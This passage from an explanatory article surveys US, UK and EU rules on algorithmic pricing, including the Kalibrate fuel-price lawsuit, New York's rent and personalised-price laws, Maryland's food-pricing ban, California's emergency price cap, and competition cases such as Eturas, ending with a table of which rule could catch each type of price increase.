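In June 2026 drivers sued Marathon, Circle K and other fuel sellers over Kalibrate, a pricing system that petrol stations use around the world, as Rico (2026) reported in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*. Hovenkamp notes that the system can reportedly send new prices straight to the pumps. The drivers allege that the stations delegated their pricing to Kalibrate and gained access to confidential information, and that the conflict with Iran doesn't explain the high prices. They rely only on California's law, whereas earlier cases relied mainly on the Sherman Act, as ArentFox Schiff (2026) points out in *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. The drivers will have to separate the software's effect from that of the oil price, which the German study did by comparing stations with and without local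 rivals.

### New York: rents based on a shared recommendation

New York's S.7882, passed in 2025, applies only to rented housing but is much stricter. Landlords may not set rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting rental information from several landlords, analysing it and recommending terms. The ban applies even if the landlord was free to reject the recommendation.

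A landlord who approves a recommended rent of $2,000 after an hour's thought is therefore no better off than one who accepts it automatically. Overriding the recommendation might help, but it isn't clear how large the change would have to be. If the software recommends $2,000 and the landlord enters $1,950, the rent may still be "based on" the recommendation. The dispute over RealPage's acceptance rate also depended on what counts as accepting a recommendation.

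Under New York's approach, a court does not have to find an agreement among competitors. The approach also forbids some harmless or useful advice, such as a recommendation to cut the rent on an empty flat. Enforcement may still be slow. In *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*, Morgan (2026) expects that investigators will have to identify which companies collect competitors' data and compare prices across markets, which could take years.

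### Personalised prices and emergency caps

Since 10 November 2025, businesses in New York that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the label "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to the price. A retailers' association argued that the requirement violated its members' freedom of speech, but a court disagreed. The state's attorney general must give a business a chance to correct a violation before seeking penalties.

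Shoppers can learn from the label that their data affected the price, but not whether they are paying more or less than others. Someone who sees it beside a $4.20 carton of milk can't tell whether the usual price is $3.80 or $4.60. The label may prompt shoppers to compare prices, and journalists can count how many shops display it.

Maryland bans the practice itself, but only for food. Covered food retailers and delivery platforms may not use consumer data to set individual prices. The law was in force by early October 2026, according to The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026). If a supermarket uses Anna's shopping history to charge her $4.20 while Ben pays $3.80, a manager's approval would not make her price legal. The supermarket can still raise the price to $4.20 for everyone. A purely random price test, like the ones on Instacart,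 might also fall outside both states' rules if it used no personal data to choose who paid more.

Price-gouging laws limit how much sellers can charge. After California declares an emergency, section 396 of its Penal Code generally prohibits sellers of essential goods and housing from charging more than 10% above their earlier price, though they can pass on increases in their own costs. A flat that rented for $2,000 before a fire can therefore rent for at most $2,200 unless higher costs justify more. This limit applies even if software recommends a higher price and people approve it.

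Alan Achterberg, in *Public Request to Address the Board of Supervisors*, a collection of letters to Los Angeles County, warned in 2026 that rental software could undermine this cap by helping landlords raise rents in parallel. It could do so below the cap, where every landlord in a district could go from $2,000 to $2,180 without breaking the rule, but landlords gain nothing by coordinating above it. Of the American rules discussed here that apply to ordinary rents and shop prices, only this cap limits a market-wide increase without proof of an agreement, a shared program or a victim of coercion.

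The cap lasts only as long as the emergency, and keeping it too long has drawbacks. Landlords complained to the county that it was still in force 14 months after the January 2025 fires and was discouraging people from offering flats. They cited county figures showing 1,885 complaints of price gouging, 260 of which officials had passed to law enforcement. Those figures don't measure how many rents were illegal, because tenants may not know what a flat cost before the fires.

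### "The software did it" in Britain and the EU

Competition authorities in Britain and the EU hold sellers responsible for what their pricing software does, even if the sellers say they didn't know how it worked. A law-firm article on Mondaq reports the same position across a range of enforcement cases. In 2016 the CMA ruled against Trod and GB eye, two online poster sellers that had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. They carried out the agreement using repricing software that was fully under human control.

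The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less explicit arrangement in *Eturas*, also in 2016. Lithuanian travel agents used a shared booking system whose operator capped online discounts at 3%, though agents could give bigger discounts by taking extra steps. The court ruled that agents who knew about the cap could be liable without any explicit agreement. They could defend themselves by publicly objecting to the cap, reporting it, or showing that they regularly gave larger discounts, but not by showing only that they were able to give them.

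This test is better than those either American appeals court has offered, because a seller can work out from it what to do. A hotel that learns its vendor is pooling rivals' data can object in writing and then price independently.

The CMA has been investigating hotel chains since February 2026 that it suspects of sharing sensitive information through a data company. Poland's authority is investigating banks and medicine wholesalers.

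The CMA can also act against tacit collusion. British law, like American law, prohibits agreements but not parallel decisions. However, the CMA can open a market investigation without evidence that anyone broke the law, and can then impose remedies, including ordering companies to sell parts of their business. Such an investigation could compare margins across every shop in a market, which an employee who approves one shop's prices can't do.

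### What each rule could catch

The rules overlap less than their number suggests. The table applies them to five price increases like the ones discussed earlier.

| Price increase | Rules that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Faulty software lists a €60 shoe at €800 | Probably none of these |
| A supermarket charges one shopper more for milk because of their data | Maryland's ban; New York's label, if the shop omits it; the GDPR only if the effect is significant |
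| An insurer's model raises car premiums by 12% | California's approval process, with a hearing if a consumer asks in time |
| Landlords follow software that pools their confidential data | New York's S.7882; the Sherman Act or AB 325 if they agreed; AB 325 if someone coerced them |
| Two shops' programs follow each other's public prices from €60 to €80 | A British market investigation; an emergency cap, if one applies |

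The law mostly leaves fixing the misplaced decimal point to the shop, which has its own reasons to do so. None of these rules would require the shop to check for the mistaken €2.40 increase either, although it has little financial reason to catch that error.

The case in the last row is the hardest to fix. Chen proposes regulating how pricing software works, including the data it uses and the strategies it commits to, instead of searching for an agreement between programs. A ban on using rivals' confidential data, like the one in the RealPage settlement, would not affect two shoe shops that read each other's prices online. A ban on using public prices would stop their software from following a rival up to €80, but it would also stop a third shop's software from detecting that €80 is easy to undercut.
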